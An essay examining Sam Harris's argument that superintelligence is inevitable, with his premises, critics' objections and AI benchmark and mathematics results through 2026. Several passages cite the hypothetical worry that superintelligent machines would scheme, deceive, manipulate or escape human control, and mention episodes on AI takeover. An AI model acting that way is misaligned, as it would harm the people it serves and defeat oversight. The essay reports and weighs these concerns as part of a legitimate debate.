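# Sam Harris's argument that superintelligence is a matter of when, not if

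## What Harris argues, and how he has put it since 2015

Sam Harris is an American author and podcast host with a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA. Since 2015 he has argued that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves unless a catastrophe stops technical progress first, and that how long this takes has no bearing on whether to worry about it. WFDD's *Sam Harris*, a public radio summary of his view, shortens this to "not a question of if but when." Harris does no AI research, and on his podcast, Making Sense (2026), he called himself "just a consumer of the news" about AI. His argument rests on a few general assumptions about intelligence and human behavior, and depends little on how any particular system works.

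Harris came to the subject in the months after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on how machines might surpass people and why their makers might fail to control them. In January 2015 he attended a closed conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico, held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a spoken account of the meeting, he recalled that his friend Elon Musk brought him there and that he arrived unsure what he thought. He was used to hearing in public discussion that nothing very frightening or very interesting would happen for 50 to 100 years, but almost nobody at the conference talked that way. Even researchers who planned to continue the work conceded that 5 to 10 years could bring "rather alarming progress." He also met Eliezer Yudkowsky there, a decision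 theorist who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for well over a decade.

When Harris got home, the online magazine Edge was collecting answers to its annual question, which that year was "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?" He answered with a short essay setting out his new view, which he has restated and adjusted since.

### The terms

Superintelligence, in this debate, means machine intelligence that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason flexibly across many domains, as people do. Narrow AI performs well in one limited domain, perhaps better than any person. Harris's usual example is the calculator in a phone.

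Harris and Yudkowsky discussed how to define intelligence in a 2018 podcast conversation. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. Harris proposed that intelligence is the ability to meet goals across a diverse range of environments, flexibly rather than by blindly repeating one strategy. Yudkowsky accepted this and made it more precise. He said that if you rank all possible futures from the one an agent likes least to the one it likes most, an intelligent agent pushes the actual outcome up that ranking. Neither definition mentions consciousness, and Harris has said from the start that a superintelligent machine might or might not be conscious.

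Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, in a way that is compatible with human interests. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky distinguished a modest version, in which the machine cures Alzheimer's disease without wrecking anything else, from a far more ambitious one, in which it brings about a good future for everyone. In an intelligence explosion, machines improve themselves faster and faster, with each generation designing a better one.

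Harris rejects the popular term "human-level" AI, which he called a "false goal" in 2015 and a "mirage" in 2018. Computers already far outdo people at memory and arithmetic, so he argues that a machine with human flexibility would surpass people from the day it first ran, unless its makers deliberately crippled it. For Harris, AGI and superintelligence therefore arrive at almost the same moment, which affects how he counts his premises.

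### The argument

Harris laid the argument out most fully at the TEDSummit in June 2016. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible or inevitable, said Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, must find a fault in one of three assumptions. With his exception written in, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, so it does not depend on biology (substrate independence).
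2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines unless something interrupts them (the continued-progress premise).
3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible (the no-peak premise).
4. Therefore, unless something interrupts them, people will eventually build superintelligence.

Harris states the exception himself. While explaining the assumption about information processing, he predicts that people who keep building more intelligent systems of atoms will end up with general intelligence "unless we are interrupted." This makes the conclusion conditional, though Harris thinks the condition is a grim one. In the talk's image of two doors, the only way to avoid superintelligence is a disaster large enough to end technical progress for good. He also relies on a claim that he does not list as an assumption. He told the audience that the speed of improvement is irrelevant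 because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone." The step from machines that get better to machines that surpass people depends on that claim.

The conclusion is only that superintelligence will arrive. Harris also believes two other things about it, and both need support beyond the numbered premises.

Harris believes superintelligence would be dangerous. In the talk, he argued that machines much more competent than people could harm them without hating them, since "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own" could be fatal. People don't hate ants, he observed, but they still destroy them when they want to put up a building. He expects trouble even from a machine that does exactly what its owners want, because under present politics it could cause unprecedented unemployment and inequality, and a mere rumor of it might push rival states toward war.

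Harris also believes that the case for concern does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Some researchers offer reassurance by saying it is 50 or 100 years off, which he calls "a total non sequitur" because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely.

A person can accept Harris's argument that superintelligence will arrive and still reject everything he says about its danger. In *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, a 2023 interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he said that virtually everyone in the debate, including people who regard alignment as a fiction, agrees that superhuman AGI will eventually exist. He said they mostly disagree about what it would mean to share the world with it. He admitted that some of his opponents hold a real view, that greater intelligence brings better ethics, but said he would bet the other way. He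 reasoned that there must be many possible kinds of superhuman mind, and that more of them would be out of line with human well-being than in line with it.

### Good and Chalmers

The argument predates Harris, who in the TED talk credited the term "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 essay, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine," Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

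The philosopher David Chalmers formalized this reasoning in 2010, in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis." He used "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines above it, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the cleverest person as people are beyond mice. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualified every premise and the conclusion with the words "absent defeaters."

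Chalmers's qualifier serves the same purpose as Harris's "unless we are interrupted" but covers more. Chalmers's possible defeaters include disasters, disinclination (people could build the machines but choose not to) and active prevention. Harris lists only disasters. He has considered a deliberate halt but does not expect one. In *More From Sam*, a Making Sense episode of December 30, 2025, he called for a global approach to AI but said that stopping its development was not "in the cards under any regime." Chalmers also put loose dates on his premises, with "before long" meaning within centuries, while Harris gives no dates for his.

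### The statements compared

Edge dates Harris's essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris, 2015), to June 7, 2015, but he wrote it earlier that year. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* records that nearly 200 people submitted answers to Edge in January. His TED talk followed in June 2016 and closely reworks the essay. Both describe a research team that thinks a million times faster than its makers, a perfect labor-saving device, and nervous Russians and Chinese, and both end with the thought that people are in the process of building a god.

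| Statement | On what intelligence needs | On continued progress | On room above the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Harris on Edge | "Mere matter" can acquire general intelligence, because the brain has | "We need only continue to produce better computers" | Not a separate premise; any AGI will outdo people at every task that counts as intelligent |
| 2016, Harris at TED | Information processing in physical systems | "We just need to keep going" | People do not stand on a peak of intelligence, "or anywhere near it, likely" |
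| 2023, The Diary Of A CEO | Intelligence is "substrate independent" | "We will keep making progress" | Missing from the list of assumptions; later, people are "nowhere near the summit" |
| 2026, Making Sense | Intelligence is "not substrate-dependent" | "We're going to build actual intelligence in our machines" | A mind no cleverer than a person's but far faster would be enough |

Harris includes substrate independence and continued progress every time, in nearly the same words, but he includes the no-peak premise only sometimes. The Edge essay omits it. In the TED talk he called it "the crucial insight" and illustrated it with a line running from a chicken through the audience to the mathematician John von Neumann and on into empty space. In his 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, he described a "huge blank space on the map" beyond the most brilliant people anyone can name, and he credited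 the point to Yudkowsky's writing and, he was fairly sure, to Bostrom's book. But in 2023 he told Bartlett that the case for superhuman AI needs "really just two assumptions," substrate independence and continued progress.

His dislike of the phrase "human-level" probably explains the shorter list. Early in the Bartlett interview he described AGI as superhuman "by definition." If every general machine is superhuman from the first day, the argument reaches superhuman AI as soon as it reaches general AI, and needs no extra premise about levels of intelligence above ours. Later in the interview, Harris said that once superhuman AGI exists, the remaining questions are how quickly it improves and how much room it has to do so. He answered the second by assuming that people are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. In 2016 he had used this no-peak premise to help show that superintelligence will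 come at all, but by 2023 he was applying it to how far ahead of people the machines will get.

Over the years, Harris has loosened the exception to include less severe disasters. In the Edge essay, only human extinction seems to count, since he writes that computers will improve "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way." In the TED talk, the interruption has to destroy civilization as people know it. Harris told Bartlett only that a failure to continue would mean "something terrible has happened," such as a world war or a pandemic far worse than COVID. He has also grown more confident. In 2015, he wrote that superhuman machines seemed "increasingly likely." A year later he said that people would "inevitably" build them, and in 2023 he said that one has to assume very little to be confident that they will.

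The essay does not discuss dates. Harris added his claim about them later and has kept to it. He made it at length in the TED talk, using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of an alien message that gives 50 years' notice. In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a Making Sense conversation of April 10, 2026 with the technology ethicist Tristan Harris, Sam Harris applied the claim to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. He called Hinton's alarm at the sudden pace of progress a non sequitur too.

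In that conversation Harris also used substrate independence in his argument about the danger of intelligent machines. Earlier, he had used it to support the prediction that superintelligence will come. Here he said that anyone who sees that intelligence does not depend on its material should expect deception, manipulation and unforeseen intermediate goals from such machines, "given what intelligence is."

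Harris told Bartlett that the way companies developed AI had surprised him. He said that he and others who followed AI safety had long assumed that laboratories would become more careful as they approached general intelligence, and would keep their strongest systems off the internet while they decided whether to release them. Instead, the companies built them in the open, with millions of users already connected. His numbered argument does not depend on this assumption, but it had shaped how much warning he expected people to get.

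Since 2024 Harris has mostly approached the subject through guests. Bostrom came on the podcast that year, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo followed on June 12, 2025. Harris (2025) describes Kokotajlo's episode, *Countdown to Superintelligence*, as covering his forecast "AI 2027" and the possible course of an intelligence explosion. In *Can We Survive AI?* (Making Sense, 2025), released on September 16, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discussed their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Making Sense, the episodes of autumn 2026 deal with the risk of losing control of AI systems (Ryan Greenblatt, September 24), the race to build AGI and the roughly 50 people deciding its course (Kevin Roose, October 20), and the odds of an AI takeover (November 19). None of these three episode descriptions mentions whether superintelligence is possible at all, the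 doubt that the three assumptions of 2016 were meant to answer.

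## First step: intelligence can be built in machines and can exceed ours

Two of Harris's three assumptions, substrate independence and the no-peak premise, are about what is possible, regardless of what people do. If either is false, people could improve their computers forever without getting superintelligence.

### Intelligence without biology

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark explains substrate independence using the example of waves. A wave has a speed, a wavelength and a frequency, and physicists can study the equations it obeys without knowing what substance it travels through. He thinks the same holds for intelligence, which he considers to be about information and computation, "not about flesh, blood or carbon atoms."

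Tegmark relied on the distinction between hardware and software when he discussed these ideas on Harris's podcast in 2017. *Notes*, a listener's summary of the conversation, outlines his three stages of life. Evolution fixes both the hardware and the software of the simplest organisms. It also fixes the hardware of people, but they can learn new software, such as a language. Life at the third stage would redesign its hardware as well. Substrate independence makes that stage conceivable because it would allow a mind to keep its software while changing its hardware.

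Harris has two pieces of evidence for the premise, but neither is a silicon machine with general intelligence. The first is the brain, which Harris described in 2015 as 1,200 cc of "salty porridge". It shows that ordinary matter can be generally intelligent, but it is living tissue. The second is the calculator, which shows that silicon can outdo people, though only at one narrow task.

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the quantum theory of computation, offers an argument to fill the gap, although he disagrees with Harris about much else. In a December 2015 conversation that Harris (2016) published as *Surviving the Cosmos*, Deutsch argued that physical objects can process information in basically one way, the way Alan Turing described. Given the right program, enough memory and enough time, any general-purpose computer can carry out any transformation of information that another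 can. If thinking is information processing, a laptop could in principle think.

Pinker, another critic of AI alarm, accepts that intelligence can be built in machines. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he treats working AI systems as proof that intelligence needs no "miraculous powers of neural tissue."

### Possible, but at what price?

A machine can be possible in principle and still need too much energy to run. The philosopher Paul Thagard bases an objection on this in his 2022 paper *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*. He argues that real information processing takes energy and that the amount a system needs depends on what it is made of, so thinking depends on its material too. He allows that engineers might still build AI by methods that ignore how human minds work.

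Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at Edinburgh, goes further in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), asking what is feasible rather than what is computable in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material and is rich enough to account for what the system does. She argues that brains fail this test. A process that can run on anything cannot exploit the peculiarities of any one material, which makes it wasteful, and more efficient processes were available to evolution. For example, a neuron's electrical spikes lead to the release of chemicals whose effects depend on the shapes of particular molecules.

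Chirimuuta cites an estimate that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, roughly 120,000 times as much. She concludes that human-like AGI would require dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of inorganic computer.

Both objections concern intelligent behavior, so Harris cannot dismiss them as puzzles about consciousness. But Chirimuuta asks what it would take to match the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and efficiency, while Harris needs only a machine that gets results, by any method, at a price somebody will pay. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 2 megawatts of electricity cost $200 an hour, which is less than many lawyers charge. Chirimuuta also concedes that a breakthrough in power generation or hardware could overturn judgments about feasibility. Harris sets no deadline, so his argument allows for a late breakthrough.

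### What consciousness has to do with it

The philosopher John Searle raised an objection that sounds more sweeping. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. The answers look like a native speaker's to people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He believed that brains produce minds through their biology, so a simulated brain no more thinks than a simulated stomach digests food.

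Searle grants the machine performance that Harris's argument needs. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, so his example cannot show that a machine must fail at any task. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Searle did argue that computers have no real intelligence or motives, and that nobody therefore need fear that they will turn on people by themselves. By Harris's definition, though, a system that reliably reaches its goals across many environments is intelligent, whether or not it understands anything.

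Thagard also uses waves as an example, but to support the opposite conclusion from Tegmark's. Poczobut, in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is Consciousness Independent of Its Substrate?"), quotes him as suggesting that simulated thinking may never be conscious, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet." Poczobut pairs this with a passage from Chalmers, who thinks consciousness arises from the brain's abstract causal organization, whatever the brain is made of. If consciousness is a physical effect of living tissue, Thagard's comparison with wetness is apt. But it does not apply to intelligent behavior, since a simulated calculator still gets the sum right.

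Harris takes no position on whether intelligent machines would be conscious. He told Deutsch that consciousness would plausibly "come along for the ride" in anything as intelligent as a person, but that he could also conceive of a godlike machine with no inner life. He considers the second possibility ethically the worst, because a conscious successor might at least be more important than the people it displaced.

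### Room above the human level

Harris's argument requires that intelligence can exceed the human level, since otherwise machines could equal people but never surpass them. At TED, he illustrated this premise by drawing a line that ran from a chicken through his audience to von Neumann and beyond. He chose von Neumann because von Neumann had impressed the greatest mathematicians and physicists of his time. Harris called it "overwhelmingly likely" that the spectrum extends much further than people conceive, but the line he drew is not evidence for the premise.

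The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who thinks the alarm about superintelligence is misguided, makes a better case for the premise than Harris does. In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, he observes that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Before the industrial age, people who saw a cheetah might have thought nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could not produce one directly and had to produce human beings first. Engineers may likewise be able to build minds much smarter than ours that evolution could not produce directly.

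Chirimuuta's energy figures also support Harris's argument. The brain evolved to run on the energy a foraging animal could get from food. Engineers can waste most of their 2 megawatts and still have far more power for thinking than a brain does.

Harris's second argument that machines will exceed human intelligence is that any general machine will be superhuman from the start. In the conversation that MIRI transcribed, he reasoned that the calculator in his phone already outperforms people, and that he expects a general AI to do so in face recognition and access to the world's data too. On The Diary Of A CEO, he added that such a machine could copy itself perfectly, and that its parts could share what they learned by swapping files.

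The two-assumption version of 2023 depends on this claim, since nothing else in it supports the step from matching people to surpassing them. The claim is not quite strong enough, because superintelligence requires exceeding people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A person holding a phone is also superhuman at arithmetic, and a machine with perfect recall could still be no better than a competent person at judging a legal case or inventing a theory. Yudkowsky agreed with Harris that "human-level" is a mirage. He cares about how well a mind copes "when reality throws you a complicated problem." Chimpanzees may be better than people at drawing ants from a nest with a stick, he said, but the skill feeds into little else. The no-peak premise was there to address whether machines can surpass people at handling complicated problems.

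### Kelly: no single ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked along a single line. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he names Harris among the smart people who believe in a takeover by superhuman AI, and argues that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects machines to beat people in many dimensions, but he doubts that any one machine will do everything better, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He also asks why human intelligence should not already be at or near the maximum, given that science knows of no other physical dimension that is infinite.

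*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) supports Kelly's objection to ranking intelligence on a ladder. It describes AI as likely to combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. It defines general intelligence much as Harris did in his conversation with Yudkowsky, by the variety of goals a system can reach and the variety of settings in which it can reach them. But the paper argues that no one can reduce this ability to a single number without making arbitrary choices.

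Kelly is probably right that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, but superintelligence does not require one. A machine that does at least as well as people on every dimension and better on most is more intelligent, however many dimensions there are. Having many dimensions prevents a ranking only while people and machines are each better on at least one.

Kelly's remaining claim is about trade-offs, which are most restrictive when resources are fixed. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial superintelligence. More brain tissue for memory leaves less room in the skull for everything else, but a computer's owner can buy more memory. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's Center for Information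 Technology Policy, also finds Kelly's case unconvincing. His question about the maximum is fair, since nobody knows where the limit on intelligence lies, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly there.

### Deutsch: people can already understand anything

Deutsch accepts that machines can think but denies that they could ever think thoughts that people couldn't. He reasons that because all computation is of one kind, anyone who can understand explanations at all can understand any explanation, given enough memory and time. In his view, more advanced programs could differ from people only in their knowledge, speed and memory.

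Harris had suggested that a superintelligent alien might have no more success teaching people than a person would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that the chicken lacks memory and does not know how to learn. He thought a chimpanzee's brain probably has enough memory, and that future surgery could in principle give it the knowledge of how to learn. People have been enlarging their memory since they invented writing, and could later use implants.

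Harris then asked Deutsch to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100, and that all later generations had stayed at 100. He argued that nobody would have come up with the idea of computation, so some minds must fall below a threshold that shuts them out of whole subjects. Deutsch rejected the premise because he regards IQ as a kind of knowledge that depends on culture. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel later challenged Deutsch with a similar example about real people. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people cannot reliably total a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether people at that level could explain quantum computing.

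Harris's conclusion does not depend on winning this dispute. Superintelligence is a matter of performance, and performance takes time and memory, so a person who would need 300 years of study to follow a machine's reasoning is not that machine's equal.

Harris made the point about speed himself, comparing the machines to teenagers who are no cleverer than their parents but think a million times faster, and so get 20,000 years to scheme in every week. Deutsch answered that the gap would open gradually, and that people could use the same hardware as brain add-ons before it grew that wide. Harris doubted that the add-ons would come in time, because building the machine might be easier than figuring out how to connect it to a brain. He repeated this at TED a few months later, adding that companies and governments in a race will probably do the easier thing first. When pressed, Deutsch agreed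 that no deep principle of computation rules out Harris's nightmare.

### Twenty thousand years in a week

Even if people do stand at the peak of intelligence, Harris can still rely on speed, and his TED arithmetic is sound. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would do a million weeks of thinking in one week, or about 19,200 years, which he rounds to 20,000. On The Diary Of A CEO he gave the same 20,000 years for two weeks, which should have been about 38,000. This error doesn't weaken his argument, but the assumption that a machine would think a million times faster is open to question. Harris says electronic circuits are about a million times faster than biochemical ones, and infers that a machine made of them "should think about a million times faster" too.

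That does not follow. A brain has some 86 billion neurons working at the same time, and a chip that reproduces so much parallel activity loses much of its speed by doing the work in sequence. Language models are an example. In 2025 a typical commercial model produced very roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 75 words. These models do much of their reasoning by writing it out, so their output speed is a rough guide to how fast they think. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the model is some 30 times faster, and a week of running gives about seven months of human-speed thought. Specialized chips can raise the model's speed at least tenfold, but that is still far below a million times human speed.

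Running many copies could make up the difference in the amount of work done. About 33,000 copies of such a model would together do a million weeks of work in a week. But 33,000 researchers working for seven months cannot do everything that one team could do in 20,000 years, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) argues from everyday experience that nobody who has used a word processor and a spreadsheet for twenty years will find Harris's claim plausible, because computers have become so much more powerful in that time that the comparison "defeats metaphor." But someone using a word processor still has to decide what to type, whereas Harris is imagining a machine that works on its own.

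Even that machine would have to wait for the results of physical experiments. Pinker points out that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and running an algorithm faster cannot replace those tests. Kelly makes the same objection about cancer and nuclear fusion, where researchers need experiments as well as ideas. A very fast mind would therefore benefit most from its speed in mathematics and programming, where it could check much of its work inside the computer. In medicine it would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

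## Second step: any progress is enough, and progress will continue

In his TED talk, Harris argued that somebody will build machines that surpass people, and he described two doors to explain why. Behind the first, computer hardware and software stop getting better. This could happen, he suggested, because of a nuclear war, a global pandemic, an asteroid impact or, as a joke, Justin Bieber becoming president. The cause would have to block improvements "permanently, generation after generation," which he said would almost by definition make it the worst event in human history. Behind the second door, people improve their machines year after year until the machines are smarter than they are.

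The two doors cover every possibility only if continued improvement is sure to reach human-level intelligence and only a catastrophe can stop that improvement. Harris supports the first condition by saying "any progress is enough," and the second by saying "there's no brake to pull."

### When small gains are enough

Suppose human ability is 100 on some scale, machine ability is 60, and machines improve every year. The table shows three patterns of improvement.

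| Year | Gains of 1 every year | Gains of 16, 8, 4 and so on | Gains of 16, 16/2, 16/3 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 76 | 76 |
| 2 | 62 | 84 | 84 |
| 3 | 63 | 88 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 65 | 91 | 96.5 |
| 7 | 67 | 91.75 | 101.5 |
| 40 | 100 | just under 92 | 128.5 |

Steady gains of 1 a year bring machines to the human level in 40 years. If each gain is half the one before, machines improve forever but never pass 92, because 16 + 8 + 4 and so on never exceeds 32. In the last column, the gains also shrink, but more slowly. Their sum has no upper limit, and machines pass 100 in year 7.

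Harris's claim therefore also requires the gains to add up to more than the distance left to cover, which they won't if they shrink too fast. Even gains that halve each year can meet this condition if they start large enough. For example, a first gain of 21 would take machines past 100 in year 5.

Sam Harris came close to stating the condition this step depends on in his April 2026 conversation with Tristan Harris on Making Sense, when he said that any increment of progress will eventually lead to a machine more intelligent than people, "provided we just keep making that progress." This is true if every increment is as large as the last, but people can work just as hard each year and make less progress.

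A short record of progress can't show which pattern machines are following. The two patterns with shrinking gains are identical for the first two years and differ by little more than a point in the third, although one stops short of the human level and the other has no limit. Even if machines pass people, they may take a very long time to get far ahead. On the last pattern, they would need about 3,500 years to reach 200.

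### Dead ends and barriers

Human brains are made of matter and reach 100, so the laws of physics can't be what stops progress at 92. But a particular method of building machines can still reach a limit. Bullets flew faster than sound for centuries before any aircraft did. Engineers spent decades improving propeller planes, but propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the first aircraft to break the sound barrier in level flight used a rocket engine. Harris's argument doesn't depend on any particular method, so a dead end for today's method would delay superintelligence without refuting his conclusion.

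Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for a more general barrier in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore think in principle. But they argue, and offer a mathematical proof, that no one can build such a machine in practice by learning from human behavior.

Dr. Ingenia is an imaginary engineer with advantages that no real engineer has. Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and Dr. Ingenia only has to find one that fits in a given amount of memory. The program only has to do slightly better than chance at choosing behavior that a person might show, and the search only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

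The proof links this task to an abstract puzzle. The solver receives inputs with yes-or-no answers, knows that one of two things is true, and must work out which. Either some small, efficient program predicts every answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that the work required grows astronomically as the inputs get longer. His proof rests on the standard assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve the puzzle, because the solver could run it on the examples several times and check whether the best resulting program beat chance on fresh examples. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's task has none either. They infer that any AI built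 in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind, and that claims of inevitability are false.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof addresses a different problem from the one it is meant to settle. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behavior, which has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of the game. But the proof needs a method that works on almost any examples a computer could generate, including ones scrambled by cryptography. Computer scientists have known for decades that no method can learn all such examples.

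Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, but machines have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. To repair the proof, its defenders would need to define human-like behavior mathematically and account for learning systems suited by design to one kind of data, such as images. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has proved that learning human behavior is feasible either.

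His objection defeats the proof as an argument against AGI. Even a repaired version would not refute Harris's conclusion, because Dr. Ingenia succeeds by matching what people do, whereas a superintelligent machine only has to get better results, as chess programs do when they beat every grandmaster without playing like one.

### Doubts about language models

Some critics make the narrower claim that today's methods are a dead end. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, told Harris in Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (January 2026) that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not lead toward AGI. He said that these models summarize accounts of the world that people have already written. When asked about a medical treatment, for instance, a language model relies on doctors' interpretations of the hospital data and doesn't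 work out the treatment's effects from the data itself.

Pearl bases this on what he calls the ladder of causation. On the lowest rung, a system detects that two things occur together. On the next, it predicts the effect of an intervention, and on the highest it works out what would have happened if events had gone differently. Each rung requires information that the one below can't supply, so he thinks more data and computing power won't be enough. But Pearl doubts only the method, since he said he saw no "computational impediments" when Harris asked about an AGI, built on any platform, that could improve itself and escape control.

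His ladder limits what a system can infer from a given kind of information. A language model that only reads has only what others have observed and concluded, but one that runs its own experiments also gets data on the effects of its interventions. So the ladder is a weaker objection to AI agents, which act as well as read, than to earlier chatbots.

The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further than Pearl in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Writing after the summer of 2026, he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible, and that if they are, people are still "many, many key technical innovations away" from them. He dismisses the laboratories' hope that their models will design better successors as a way to avoid technical details. Newport is right that a plan to have AI invent the missing methods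 does not supply those methods. But he names none of the missing innovations, so it is hard to judge how many there are or how long they would take.

### The record to late 2026

Recent results don't show the shrinking gains we would expect if today's methods were close to a dead end. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of expert-level questions across many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools.

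Unlike most jobs, exam questions have short answers that a grader can check. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent and two other recent models on about 21 percent.

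AI has proved mathematical results that people had been unable to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

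These results are strong evidence that progress has continued so far. They also undermine the practical prediction of van Rooij and colleagues that AI performance "cannot scale up." The researchers expected AI to look impressive but fail stricter tests. But a computer-checked proof is correct whether or not its author resembles a person, and the judgment that a freelance project meets a professional standard is also about the result.

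The results do not show that superintelligence will follow. A test score doesn't measure ability the way the scale from 60 to 100 does, since nobody knows how much harder the last questions are than the first. The best agent still fails on more than half of the freelance projects. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the work, but a superintelligence would also have to excel where feedback is slow or ambiguous. Two years of rapid gains could still be followed by a slowdown, as the first rows of the table illustrate.

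### Reasons to keep going

Harris gives two reasons why people will not stop improving AI. One is that intelligence is too valuable. People need it to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, to understand economies and to improve climate science. On The Diary Of A CEO he added that the rewards don't depend on a breakthrough, because even a 3 percent improvement "pays for itself."

Whether progress continues depends on what it costs. If each gain is smaller and costs more than the last, investors will eventually lose money on the next one. Funders cut their support for AI research in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after it failed to meet expectations. Researchers call these periods AI winters. No catastrophe caused them, so Harris's list of things that could slow progress is too short. But both winters ended, and his argument allows for delays.

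His other reason is that rivals are racing. He told the TED audience that a six-month lead in superintelligence would be worth at least 500,000 years of work, assuming machines think a million times faster than people. Whatever the exact number, if each competitor expects the winner to dominate the world, none will want to stop first. In April 2026 Harris called this the reasoning that people "can't break free of," and asked how anyone could become slow and careful while racing China.

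Harris also sees growing dependence on AI as an obstacle to stopping it. He told Bartlett that once hospitals, aircraft and missile systems rely on AI, there will be "nothing to turn off." When he raised this with the investor Marc Andreessen, Andreessen said people could turn off the internet, which Harris found hard to take seriously. But people could keep using the systems they have without building more powerful ones.

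### A deliberate halt

Harris's two doors leave out a deliberate halt, in which people see where the work is heading and decide not to finish it. They could do this without giving up progress in computing, the outcome behind his first door. Newport points out that the systems that drive cars and predict protein shapes have little to do with large language models, so restraining the companies that build the largest models would leave much of AI research untouched.

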